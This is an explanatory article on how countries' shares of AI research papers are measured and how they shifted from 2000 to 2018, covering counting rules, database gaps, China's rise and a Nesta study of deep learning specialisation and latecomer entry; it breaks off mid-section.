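# National shares of AI research and whether new countries can still enter

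## How a country's share of AI research is measured

A handful of countries produce most of the world's research on artificial intelligence (AI), and their order has changed more than once since 2000. The United States and the European Union led in 2000, but by 2025 China was publishing more AI papers than the two combined, according to Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Policymakers watch these rankings for hints of how innovative a country is and whether its research money is working, according to *Counting AI Research*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. For lower-ranked countries, the rankings also bear on the harder question of whether a late entrant, one that begins serious work after others have taken the lead, can still catch up.

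A country's share of AI research is usually measured as the percentage of the world's AI papers in a year that are credited to it through their authors' institutions. Because this measure is relative, a country's share can fall while its output grows. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts roughly 102,000 AI papers worldwide in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. A country whose share halved over that period would still have published about a quarter more papers in 2024 than in 2013. Shares also add up to 100%, so China's rise lowers other countries' shares even if none of them publishes less. Some researchers use shares to compute further measures, such as a specialisation index (a country's share of deep learning research divided by its share of a wider body of research) or the Herfindahl-Hirschman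 index (HHI) of concentration, and any quirk in the shares affects those measures too.

### What goes into a share

Every count starts from a database, and no database is complete. Researchers long relied on two commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, which have well-kept records but a strong bias towards English, according to *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*. OpenAlex, a free and open competitor launched in 2022, holds more than 245 million publications, according to the *OpenAlex Methodological note* from OECD.AI, the AI data site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Hung and Stanford HAI both use OpenAlex.

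Missing Chinese-language papers affect national rankings more than any other gap in the data. CSET tries to fill this gap by adding China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a Chinese-language database, to five mostly English-language sources, and warns that its counts may differ from others as a result. But some public figures based on CSET's data still exclude many of these papers. *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), omits articles published only in Chinese. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which charts CSET's numbers, covers only articles with an English title or abstract. Stanford HAI also counts only English-language publications. These exclusions lower China's share and, to some degree, the share of any other country whose researchers publish in languages other than English.

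The next step is to decide which papers are about AI. OECD.AI counts every paper that OpenAlex tags "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". It includes a paper on computer vision or speech recognition only if the paper also has one of those two tags, so its count tends to be low. Stanford HAI starts with the papers that OpenAlex files under computer science, then uses a classifier to match their titles and abstracts to a catalogue of about 15,000 topics, 2,369 of them in AI. This presumably excludes an AI paper that OpenAlex files under medicine. CSET favours a model trained on labels that experts gave to papers on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before or without formal publication. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* reports that the alternatives missed more of the papers from important AI conferences.

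These choices can determine which country comes first. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* compares its own numbers for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. Both looked at machine-learning papers in the top tenth by citations, but ASPI put China ahead while CSET put the United States ahead. ASPI searched Web of Science for keywords, while CSET used its merged database and its own field labels. ASPI also split the credit for joint papers, which CSET did not, and the two drew their top tenth from different pools of papers. With so many differences, it is hard to tell which changed the result, and neither institute made an obvious mistake.

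Analysts assign papers to countries using the addresses listed on them. As Our World in Data points out, this reflects where an author worked at the time, not their country of origin, so a Chinese-born researcher at Stanford adds to the American total. In Hung's figures, "China" means the mainland, since OpenAlex gives Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan their own codes. The European Union excludes the United Kingdom in every year, including those when it was a member, but a figure for "Europe" in another source may well include Britain. Researchers with posts in two countries are hard to assign under any rule, and the result depends on how OpenAlex recorded them.

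### Whole and fractional counting

Measuring a country's share also requires deciding how to credit papers written by researchers in more than one country. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* gives the example of a paper with six authors, four at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one. Fractional counting divides a single credit among the countries in proportion to their number of authors. Whole counting gives each country one full credit, so the paper is counted three times.

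| Rule | United States | China | France | Credits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional counting | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If *n* people write a paper and *a* of them work in a given country, fractional counting gives that country *a*/*n* of a credit, and whole counting gives it one full credit if *a* is at least 1. For the shares to add up to 100%, a country's share has to be its credits for the year divided by all countries' credits.

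The counting rule changes shares as well as totals. If we add a second, invented paper by two authors who both work in China, fractional counting gives China 1 1/6 of 2 credits, or 58%, the United States 33% and France 8%. Whole counting gives China 2 of 4 credits, or 50%, and the other two countries 25% each. France supplied one of the eight authors, and its share is three times as large under whole counting. Whole counting favours countries that often appear as the smaller partner on international papers and disadvantages those whose researchers mostly write with each other.

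Fractional counting keeps the world total equal to the number of papers and stops the growth of co-authorship from inflating every country's output, which is why Hung prefers it. However, it assumes that all of a paper's authors did the same amount of work. CSET uses whole counting, which gives each country full credit, because outsiders cannot see who contributed how much. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data do the same, and OECD.AI publishes both versions. The choice matters in AI because many papers are international collaborations. CSET found that 28% of highly cited American AI papers in 2021 were joint work with Chinese institutions, and whole counting adds each of these papers in full to both countries' totals.

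### Why two sources disagree about 2024

For 2024, Stanford HAI puts China at 17.8% of AI publications and the United States at 7.3%. Hung, using OECD.AI's series, puts China at 33.1%, almost twice as high. Both start from OpenAlex, and most of the gap comes from papers that aren't assigned to any country.

When OpenAlex has no affiliation for a paper's authors, Stanford HAI labels the paper "unknown" and keeps it in the total. These papers made up 39.3% of the total in 2024, more than twice China's share. OpenAlex has affiliations for only about 51% of the AI publications in OECD.AI's selection, and, as Hung explains, OECD.AI's country shares cover only those publications. To make Stanford HAI's shares comparable, one can exclude the unknown papers and divide each remaining share by 60.75%, the part of the total with a known country. China's share is then 17.76 / 60.75, or 29.2%.

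| Share of AI publications, 2024 | As published | Unknown papers set aside |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| India | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 39.3% | – |

This closes about three quarters of the gap for China and leaves almost no gap for the United States. Hung's figure for the American share in 2025 is 12.0%, up 7.2% from the year before, which implies about 11.2% for 2024.

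The calculation assumes that papers without a known country are distributed among countries like papers with one, which is doubtful. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn (2025) checked more than 13 million journal articles in all fields. In the November 2025 version of OpenAlex, 84% of articles from 2023 had an institution on record, but only 54% of those from 2025 did. The loss varied widely by publisher. Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, had institutions for 6.3% of its 2025 articles, while Wiley's coverage held steady between versions of the database. Jahn's probable explanation is that Wiley sends affiliations to Crossref, a shared registry of publications, and Elsevier does not, and that technical faults at OpenAlex added to the loss. A country whose researchers favour Elsevier's journals will therefore have more of its papers recorded without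 a country than one whose researchers favour Wiley's.

Preprints are another weakness in these measurements. Nobody had open affiliation data for all of arXiv until COMET (2026), a project to improve publication records, extracted it with a small language model. Such gaps would lower the measured share of countries where many researchers post preprints but never submit them to journals.

The error in the adjusted figures depends on where the papers of unknown origin come from. Stanford HAI's numbers alone are consistent with a Chinese share anywhere from 17.8%, if none of the unknown papers are Chinese, to 57.0%, if all of them are. To reach Hung's 33.1%, China would need about 39% of the unknown papers, compared with 29% of the known ones, which is plausible. China's lead over the United States is much more certain than either country's exact share. The United States would draw level only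 if its share of the unknown papers exceeded China's by about 27 percentage points, for example 40% to 13%. An American advantage over India of less than one percentage point among the unknown papers would reverse India's narrow lead over the United States.

The remaining four-point gap between 29% and 33% may come from such a tilt or from the other choices. The two sources define an AI paper differently, and only Stanford HAI limits its count to papers in English. Stanford HAI also uses whole counting, while Hung uses fractional counting. If Chinese papers have foreign co-authors less often than American and European papers do, whole counting alone would lower China's share, as in the two-paper example. The download date matters too, because Hung downloaded the series in late 2025 and warns that values for the same year can differ between downloads. Since then, OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall*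 (2026) has announced a repair that restored missing institutions to about 20 million works, so anyone who repeats the calculation now may get different shares.

Missing addresses can also distort a trend. Stanford HAI reports that the American share of publications fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, the same year that the share with no known country jumped. Some of that fall, conceivably all of it, may be due to American papers with missing addresses.

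### Other yardsticks

Even a perfect count of papers would miss a good deal of AI research. Companies made 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but only 11.5% of the 2024 publications with a known affiliation came from companies. CSET warns that companies and militaries publish less than universities, and that research output alone does not show who leads in a technology. Analysts therefore use several other measures alongside paper counts.

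Citations measure how much attention a paper has drawn, but older papers have had longer to collect them. OECD.AI therefore divides a paper's citations by the number of years between its publication and the upcoming year, and labels the paper "high quality" if its score is in the top quarter. Hung calls these papers high-impact publications, because citations do not measure rigour or novelty. The threshold is lower than the label suggests. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* sets it at 0.946 citations a year, so a 2021 paper scored in 2025 is rated "high" with five citations and "low" with four. Other analysts use the top 10%, the top 5% or the hundred most-cited papers, and CSET found that the comparison between the United States and China changes with the threshold.

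Citation habits affect all of these versions. A large research community can raise its own papers' citation counts by citing them. In a comparison by CSET, highly cited Chinese AI papers got only 35% of their citations from outside China. Databases also lose references, as well as addresses. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* reports that OpenAlex has no reference list for 57% of articles from the Global South with below-median institutions and journals, so the works those articles cite get no credit for those citations.

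Analysts often count people by treating authors at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference, as a sample of the world's top AI researchers. Machine-learning researchers present much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers select the papers. Authors' names let analysts find out where each person studied and works now, which they cannot learn from a count of papers. The sample leaves out people whose employers keep their work private, and it under-represents specialists who prefer other conferences, such as those in robotics. Wider counts of people also have gaps. Stanford HAI's figures for AI authors and inventors come from Zeki, a data company that covers only talent outside China, so they cannot be used to determine whether China or the United States has more of them.

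Patents are more closely tied to commerce, since they record inventions that somebody thought worth protecting. Stanford HAI searches a European Patent Office database for AI patents by keyword and classification code, and counts each family of related filings once. It assigns each patent to the country whose office granted it first, so an American company's patent counts toward China's total if the Chinese office was the first to grant it. Patent law and standards also vary by country, companies keep many methods secret, and a granted patent may turn out to have no use.

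Of the available measures, lists of notable models most closely reflect what the leading companies build. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, based on an advance in performance, historical importance or a high citation rate. Stanford HAI then credits each model to every country with an author's institution on the accompanying paper, so a model from two countries counts once for each. The list is incomplete. It leaves out any system that a company never announces, and Epoch AI keeps adding older models, which changes the totals for past years. The number of models is also a poor measure of their quality, because a small model with one clever idea counts as much as the most capable system in the world. Where a country has only a few entries, a single company can supply most of them.

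## 2000 to 2012: China first overtakes the United States in paper counts

In 2000 the 27 countries that now make up the European Union produced 29.5% of the world's AI publications and the United States 27.6%. Japan had 8.9%, the United Kingdom 8.0%, and China 4.9%, about the same as France. By 2010 China's share was 28.7%, larger than the United States' or the EU's, but by 2015 it had fallen to 17.0%. Accounts of China's rise tend to leave out that fall. These are Hung's figures, which use fractional counting and cover only papers with a known country.

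| Share of AI publications | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (27) | 29.5% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% |
| Japan | 8.9% | 9.2% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| United Kingdom | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% |
| India | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| All other countries | 20.0% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 27.0% |

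China passed the United States in paper counts between 2005 and 2006. Its share peaked in 2009 and then fell to a low in 2016. In 2015 it was still slightly ahead of the United States but had fallen behind the EU again.

Other databases also show China overtaking the United States, but at dates ranging from 2004 to 2015. Elsevier, which owns Scopus, put the date at 2004 in a 2018 report, according to VentureBeat's *China could lead world in AI research in coming years*. Cady and Etzioni's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* used Microsoft Academic Graph and put it at 2006. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* also gives 2006. Ish, Lohn and Curriden's *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2019) searched Scopus for 64 AI keywords and found that China drew level in mid-2008. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), by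 Min, Zhao and colleagues, used DBLP, a curated bibliography of computer science, and found a date of 2014 or 2015, depending on how international papers were treated.

The match between Hung's date and Cady and Etzioni's provides less support than two independent sources would, because OpenAlex is the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph. The late date from DBLP is more informative. DBLP is curated and probably leaves out many minor conferences, so China may have led in AI papers of all kinds for eight or nine years before it led in this narrower set.

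### Why China's share rose

Chinese output was growing fast well before it overtook American output. The trend Ish and colleagues fitted to their data implies that Chinese output grew about 34% a year until mid-2008, compared with 11% for American output. The American share therefore halved while the number of American papers kept rising.

China's national science programme for 2006 to 2020 may have added to the surge in publications, but it cannot have started it, because Cady and Etzioni date the beginning to about 2001 and China already had 18.3% of publications in 2005. Government programmes are nonetheless a common explanation. Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018), in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, attribute the increase around 2008 to the national science programme and to other funding and incentives, though they call this speculation.

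The growth of China's universities is a more plausible explanation, since academic institutions contributed to about 92% of Chinese AI papers in 2017, by Shoham and colleagues' count. But this is still conjecture, as neither they nor Hung test it by comparing the number of papers with the number of university staff or students.

The evidence that Chinese researchers had an incentive to publish is firmer, although it concerns science in general rather than AI. *China's SCI-indexed publications* (2020) reports that research evaluations in China relied on papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), a selective list of journals, until two ministries moved to end the practice. It is unknown how many AI papers this incentive produced. The incentive also applied to journal papers, while at least part of the surge came from conferences.

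Elsevier itself describes China's figure for 2008 to 2012 as somewhat inflated by a "glut of conferences" in *Artificial intelligence* (2019), a digest for an American government commission. Many of those conferences were poor. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of conference papers, later retracted more than 7,300 abstracts, most of them by authors in China. Teschler (2021), in *Don't believe everything you read in conference proceedings*, asserts that most of the retractions came from fake conferences, set up mainly to collect Chinese government bounties for published research. Teschler notes elsewhere that most of the abstracts came from conferences held between 2009 and 2011, which fits the peak in China's share.

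The bounty story is hard to check because IEEE rarely explained its retractions. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counts 10,094 IEEE retractions across all years and subjects, and 9,526 of the notices give little or no information about the cause. Authors in China appear on 91.6% of the retracted items but 25.9% of IEEE's publications.

The retracted abstracts could not account for the whole surge either. They cover every subject that IEEE publishes, and 1,281 came from a single 2011 conference on e-business and e-government, according to Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions. Even if all 7,300 had been about AI, they would have added only some 2,400 papers a year over three years. Shoham and colleagues' figures imply that China already had roughly 6,000 AI papers in Scopus in 2007, before any of these conferences took place.

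Changes in what the databases index could have the same effect as a glut of conferences. In 2008 Thomson Reuters merged its conference indexes into Web of Science, according to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019). That merger is well established, but it can't explain the peaks in the counts above, because none of them uses Web of Science. A similar change at Scopus or in OpenAlex's sources might explain them, but that is a guess.

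### Why it fell again

The fall looks deeper in some sources than in others. de Kleijn-Lloyd (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives Scopus shares for five-year periods, in which China slips only from 26% in 2008–2012 to 24% in 2013–2017. Five-year averages hide short swings, and Shoham and colleagues, who plot Scopus data year by year, mention a spike and drop in Chinese papers around 2008. In DBLP, however, Min and colleagues found that Chinese output kept climbing strongly. This difference would make sense if the papers that disappeared came mostly from minor conferences that DBLP doesn't list, but the evidence is indirect, and Elsevier does not say how many papers its "glut" involved.

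Faster growth elsewhere also reduced China's share. Research Information's *China leads way as AI accelerates* reports Elsevier figures showing that world AI output grew by less than 5% a year from 2008 to 2012 and by more than 12% a year from 2013 to 2017. If Chinese output had stayed flat after 2010 while the world total grew by 5% a year for two years and 12% a year for the next three, China's share would have fallen from 28.7% to about 18.5%, close to the 17.0% that Hung reports for 2015. The calculation is rough because it applies growth rates from Scopus to shares from OpenAlex, but it shows that a long pause in growth could produce most of the fall without any collapse in Chinese research.

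Between 2010 and 2015, China's share fell by 11.6 percentage points. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom together gained only 1.3 points, while India gained 4.7 and the "all other countries" group gained 6.7.

### Did China catch up by imitation?

The subjects that researchers chose offer another way to see how China caught up. Ish and colleagues calculated what fraction of each country's papers fell under each of their 64 keywords, year by year, and compared the results using a measure called total variation distance:

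Δ = ½ Σ |*p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*)|

*p*(*k*) and *q*(*k*) are the fractions of the two countries' papers that have keyword *k*, and the sum runs over all keywords. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no keywords. If one country had 60% of its papers on neural networks and 40% on decision trees, and the other had the reverse, the distance would be 0.2.

The same method, applied across years, shows that China's mix of subjects in the 2000s was closer to the American mix of the 1990s than to the American mix of the 2000s. Much of the difference came from neural networks, the family of methods that includes deep learning. Researchers in both countries took them up in large numbers around 1990, more heavily in China. American researchers moved on to other methods around 2000, and Chinese researchers were slower to do so. After 2010 the two mixes became much more alike.

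China also matched the United States in total papers before it matched it across individual topics. For each keyword, Ish and colleagues measured how many years China took to publish as many papers as the United States had in a given year. For example, American institutions published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, and China first passed that number in 1993, a lag of six years. The average lag across keywords reached zero in about mid-2011, three years after China matched the United States in total volume. The true date may be later, because the average excludes keywords in which China had not caught up by 2018.

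These results are based on English-language papers and on keywords taken from a software manual and conference programmes of 2018 and 2019, so subjects that had gone out of fashion by then are probably missing. They also leave out a large Chinese-language literature. A search for "machine learning" in Chinese returned 10,733 results on CNKI, while the English term returned 4,365 papers with Chinese affiliations on Scopus. Ish and colleagues also doubt that the lag shows Chinese research was less effective. In hindsight, staying with neural networks for longer is weak evidence of being behind.

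Min and colleagues treat the lag as a sign of imitation. They apply to countries the term "mimetic isomorphism", which sociologists use for organisations that become similar by copying each other. In their account, China quickly copied American research topics and policies, with heavy domestic investment, and then began to set its own direction. They contrast this with South Korea, where companies learned from foreign partners and sold their products abroad.

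To test this, they compared the keywords of papers by purely Chinese teams with those of papers by purely American teams. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keywords two lists share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. For each year of American papers, they found the year whose Chinese papers were most similar. The gap between the two years averaged 5.6 years for American papers from 2000 to 2009 and was longest for those from 2007, which most resembled Chinese papers from 2016. It was five years in 2010, one year in 2015, and gone by 2018.

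The method itself produces part of that decline. The data end in 2019, so American papers from 2018 could show a gap of at most one year. The result for 2015 is more convincing, because a gap of up to four years was possible and the best match was only one year away. Both studies find that Chinese topics trailed American ones in the 2000s, but it is unclear when this ended. Ish and colleagues see the gap closing from 2010, when Min and colleagues still measure a gap of five years.

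A lag is also weak evidence of copying, because researchers in any country that joins a field late will read the existing literature and work on problems that others have already taken up. To show that China imitated the United States in particular, one would want to run the same test on Japan, Germany or India, or check whether Chinese papers cited the American work they resembled. Min and colleagues compared only China and the United States. They also did not measure foreign investment in AI, so the contrast with South Korea is untested. They concede that it is difficult to say whether China directly imitated American policy.

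Their authorship data show that most of the growth was domestic. Chinese authors wrote more than 70% of China's AI papers without foreign co-authors, and fewer than 12% had American co-authors. The National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators* cites a study that put the share with foreign co-authors at more than half, which is hard to reconcile with this count. If Min and colleagues are right, Chinese researchers learned from American work mainly by reading it or training abroad, and much less by writing papers with Americans.

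### Volume and influence

In 2006 China had more AI papers than the United States by most counts, but few people would have called it the leader, and its papers were less likely to be highly cited. Min and colleagues took the most-cited fifth of each year's papers and divided the number each country had by the number expected from its output. A country with 80,000 papers should have 16,000 in the top fifth, so if it has only 8,000, its score is 0.5. China's score was about 0.5 in 2000 and was approaching 1 by the end of the 2010s. The American score was almost always above 1.5. In the early 2000s, an American AI paper was therefore roughly three times as likely as a Chinese one to be among the most cited.

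Shoham and colleagues found that Chinese AI authors were cited 44% more in 2016 than in 2000, relative to the world average. American authors were still cited 83% more than that average, and European authors were close to it.

Some of this gap reflects who reads and cites the papers. Elsevier suggests that China's citation impact may be low because its papers are read mainly within the region, and Min and colleagues suspect that Chinese papers receive a small share of their citations from abroad for a similar reason. Citation counts are also slow to reflect a recent rise in a country's influence. The best Chinese work showed early signs of improvement. Cady and Etzioni point out that Chinese authors won best-paper awards at two major conferences, AAAI and ACL, in 2012, although American authors were well ahead in such awards overall.

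By Cady and Etzioni's count, China still had a slightly smaller share of the most-cited tenth of papers than the United States in 2018 (26.5% against 29%), twelve years after passing it in total papers. A late entrant could evidently build up a large output within a decade, but its work took much longer to draw as much attention from other researchers.

China's size makes it a poor model for most countries, but other countries also gained ground. India and the "all other countries" group produced 33% of the non-Chinese papers in Hung's totals in 2010 and 42% in 2015. Canada, South Korea and Singapore belong to that group but contributed little to the increase, which came mostly from India and from countries with smaller or newer AI research communities.

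## 2012 to 2018: Deep learning reorders the field and a study sees entry closing

Deep learning spread quickly after 2012, and within a few years researchers in almost every branch of computer science were using it. Counts of all AI papers don't show this change of method, and countries that had done well with older methods would not necessarily do well with the new one. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, traced where deep learning research took place. They found that its geography had shifted and then begun to settle, and they suggested that the window of opportunity for new entrants "might be closing down".

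### What changed in 2012

Deep learning trains software to recognise patterns using a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, explain its advantage with the example of finding a face in a photograph. One way to find a face is to look for a nose, but a nose is very hard to define in terms of pixels because noses differ and their appearance changes with shadows and viewing angle. In a deep network, the first layers learn to detect simple features such as contours, and later layers combine them into more complex ones. The network learns these features from many examples, so programmers don't have to define them.

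Research on neural networks, the basis of deep learning, was decades old by 2012. Bianchini and colleagues describe a first wave from the 1940s to the 1960s, a second in the 1980s and 1990s, and a third that began around 2006. Klinger and colleagues attribute the third wave's success to large labelled datasets from the web and to powerful graphics chips originally developed for video games.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, published a paper on a deep network that sorted photographs into categories far more accurately than rival methods. Klinger and colleagues call the paper a landmark and split their data at 2012. By their count, deep learning made up 3% of computer science papers before that year and 15% afterwards.

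The shift to deep learning could help newcomers because AI researchers tend to publish their findings, software and test datasets openly, and anyone could buy the necessary chips. Experience with older methods had also lost some of its value.

### Why a new technology can let newcomers in

Klinger and colleagues treat deep learning as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and that many industries can use. The steam engine, the electric motor and the microprocessor are standard examples. They borrowed economists' theory of the life cycle of industrial products to predict how research on such a technology would spread between countries.

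When a technology is new, nobody knows which version of it will succeed. Early car makers, for instance, tried steam, electricity and petrol side by side. Established firms have little advantage at this stage because they don't know which skills they will need either, so new firms and regions can enter fairly easily. Eventually one version, which economists call the dominant design, becomes standard. Firms then focus on making it more efficiently, which favours large producers, and activity gathers in fewer places. If deep learning followed this path, national rankings would be volatile at first and then settle, with a growing share of the research in the leading countries.

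Economists have also studied the same process from the viewpoint of poorer countries trying to catch up. Pérez and Soete (1988), in *Catching up in technology*, split the cost of entering an industry into fixed investment, the cost of acquiring the necessary knowledge, and the cost of gaining experience and skills. These costs rise and fall as a technology ages, so the total depends on when a country enters. Pérez (2001), in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target*, divides the life of a technology into four phases and argues that latecomers can enter most easily in the first and last.

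| Phase | What helps a latecomer | What holds a latecomer back |
|---|---|---|
| First | Much of the knowledge is public, experience matters little and investment costs are fairly low | Entry takes scientific knowledge and good local infrastructure |
| Second and third | Markets are growing | Leading firms hold the patents and the experience |
| Fourth | Production is routine and can use unskilled labour | Plants are expensive, and little profit or growth remains |

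Pérez argues that a poor country has a better chance of catching up at the start of a technological revolution than in the middle of one, because the early knowledge is often available from universities, while the later knowledge comes from practice and stays inside the leading firms and their suppliers. Long experience with the previous technology can even be a handicap, because firms have to abandon habits that used to work. Entering in the fourth phase can give a country basic industrial skills, but Pérez considers it extremely unlikely to catch up that way. The better strategy would be to build skills with mature technologies and use those skills to enter a new one early.

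According to *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers*, windows of opportunity come from events outside a latecomer's control, and its success also depends on how its firms and institutions respond, which nobody can plan in detail. Policymakers have nonetheless taken a simple lesson from this literature, which is that countries should enter early. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, urges developing countries to enter green technologies now, at the start of the transformation, or risk falling behind again.

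The theory is too loose to give a firm forecast for AI. Pérez allows a technology's life to last from a few years to several decades, so it is hard to tell which phase a young technology has reached. Scholars also disagree about how many technological revolutions there have been and how to classify AI. Pérez and Murray Leach (2021), in *Technological Revolutions*, hold that such frameworks can't be judged correct or incorrect. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?*, propose thinking of AI as a "large technical system" instead of a general-purpose technology.

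### How the study found deep learning papers

Klinger and colleagues started with the roughly 1.3 million papers then on arXiv and kept about 134,000 in computer science and statistical machine learning. They matched 90% of these by title to records in Microsoft Academic Graph, which provided citation counts and the authors' institutions. The matching was also meant to remove papers that had never appeared in a journal or at a conference. They then used a separate register of research institutes to assign the papers to countries and to smaller regions such as American states. The final data contained about 240,000 pairs of a paper and an institution, so a paper from two institutions appears twice, which is closer to whole counting than to fractional counting.

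To pick out the deep learning papers, they used an algorithm called CorEx, which searches for groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. It needs no list of search terms in advance. CorEx produced 28 such groups, or topics, and two of them contained terms such as "neural network", "deep learning" and "convolutional neural networks". Each word in a topic has a weight, and a paper's score for the topic is the sum of the weights of the words that its abstract contains:

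*S* = Σ *Tᵢ* δ*ᵢ*

*Tᵢ* is the weight of word *i*, and δ*ᵢ* is 1 if the word is in the abstract and 0 if it isn't. Klinger and colleagues counted a paper as deep learning if its score on either topic was at least half the weight of that topic's heaviest word. For example, if the heaviest word weighed 0.8, a paper needed a score of at least 0.4. An abstract with two words weighted 0.3 and 0.2 would pass, as would one with only the heaviest word.

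This rule selected about 11% of the papers. The study gives the number as 15,062 in one place and 15,602 in another, presumably a typo. When Klinger and colleagues required a paper to pass on both topics, only 1,604 remained. They inspected samples from both sets, found them similarly relevant and kept the larger set.

The looser rule probably lets in some papers on older kinds of neural network, especially from before 2012. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, defined deep learning differently. They identified it by keyword and, as Klinger and colleagues point out, excluded computer vision. In the arXiv data, computer vision is one of the main uses of deep learning, so a country strong in vision would look quite different under the two definitions.

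Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2019) left papers by multinational companies out of the geographical results in *Deep learning, deep change?* because they could not reliably tie such companies to one location. They added a note about this when they revised the study. The omission is large, since Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Huawei were among the most active institutions in the data. It probably affects the United States and China more than most countries.

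Before comparing countries, Klinger and colleagues checked whether deep learning behaved like a general-purpose technology. Its share of papers had grown fivefold, and it had gained ground in almost every branch of computer science. Deep learning papers also received an average of 6.2 citations a year, compared with 2.5 for the other papers. This is decent evidence that deep learning spread rapidly within computer science, but little evidence about its spread in industry, where the economic effects of a general-purpose technology would have to appear.

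### The specialisation index

Large countries publish more of everything, so the number of deep learning papers is a poor guide to how far a country has moved into the field. Klinger and colleagues instead used a specialisation index, which economists call relative comparative advantage. For country *i* it is:

Index*ᵢ* = (*Dᵢ* / *Cᵢ*) / (*D* / *C*)

*Dᵢ* is the country's number of deep learning papers, and *Cᵢ* is its number of papers in all the arXiv subjects in the study. *D* and *C* are the corresponding world totals. Suppose the world publishes 100,000 computer science papers, including 10,000 on deep learning, and one country publishes 2,000 papers, including 300 on deep learning. Deep learning makes up 15% of the country's papers and 10% of the world's, so the country's index is 1.5. Dividing its share of the world's deep learning papers (3%) by its share of all papers (2%) gives the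 same result.

The index measures how much a country specializes in deep learning, not how much it publishes. The United States had about a third of the deep learning papers and about a third of the others, so its index over the whole period must have been close to 1, even though it published more deep learning research than any other country. Like a share, the index can fall while output grows. If deep learning rose to 20% of the world's papers and 24% of the example country's papers, the country's index would drop from 1.5 to 1.2. If its total stayed at 2,000 papers, its deep learning papers would rise from 300 to 480.

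The index is also unreliable for countries with few papers, where one or two more can change it a great deal, so Klinger and colleagues compared only the more active countries. They also dropped papers with fewer citations than the median for their year, to try to remove weak work. This leaves about half of the papers, so "highly cited" in these comparisons is a much lower bar than the top quarter or top tenth that other analysts use.

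### Which countries gained

China was the most specialised country. Its share of deep learning papers was more than twice its share of other papers, and the highest index on the map in the 2019 revision, 1.73, is presumably China's. However, China's index had hardly changed since 2012, so Klinger and colleagues infer that its strength in AI predated the deep learning boom. This fits what Ish and colleagues found, that Chinese researchers stayed with neural networks after many Americans had moved on. It also makes China a poor example of a country that used the opportunity of 2012 to enter AI research, because it was already established in the field.

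Singapore and South Korea are better examples, because their specialisation grew rapidly after 2012. Canada and the United States also became more specialised, the United States after what Klinger and colleagues describe as a slow start. In Europe, every country they charted became less specialised except the United Kingdom and France, and France remained below the world average. The countries that became less specialised may still have published more deep learning papers each year, but their research was shifting to deep learning more slowly than the rest of the world's.

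Differences within countries were just as large. The index for Oxfordshire, home to the University of Oxford, rose more than sevenfold, and California, New York and Maryland all became more specialised. So did most of the regions with the largest output, which suggests that size was an advantage. Bavaria was the only European Union region among the ten with the most deep learning papers. Europe's poor showing is partly due to how regions were defined, since the data split London into its boroughs but count California as one region.

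Two further results led to the claim about the closing window. Klinger and colleagues compared the index across the 50 most active countries for each year from 2009 to 2017. The values were widely scattered at first but later converged, and fewer countries were very highly specialised. They also found that the top ten countries' share of the better-cited deep learning papers fell suddenly around 2012 and then grew again. The chart's scale runs only from 50% to 70%, so the top ten published at least about half of these papers even at the low point. The share of the top 30 regions followed a similar course.

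### Why some regions specialised more than others

Klinger and colleagues also asked what helps a place become a centre of deep learning. They expected a region with both related research and companies that could use it to do better than a region with only the research. Researchers and companies may each wait for the other to commit to a new technology, and they can break this deadlock more easily when they are close enough to talk.

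The researchers measured industry with CrunchBase, a directory that listed about 257,000 technology organisations. To see which industries were related to deep learning, they trained a model to predict a company's sector from its description and ran it on the abstracts of research papers. Deep learning abstracts most often resembled the descriptions of companies in data analytics, AI and software. The method is clever, but it measures similar language as much as similar work. For example, it linked game theory, a branch of mathematics, to the gaming industry.

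The test itself was a regression on 451 regions, the top quarter of all regions by activity on arXiv:

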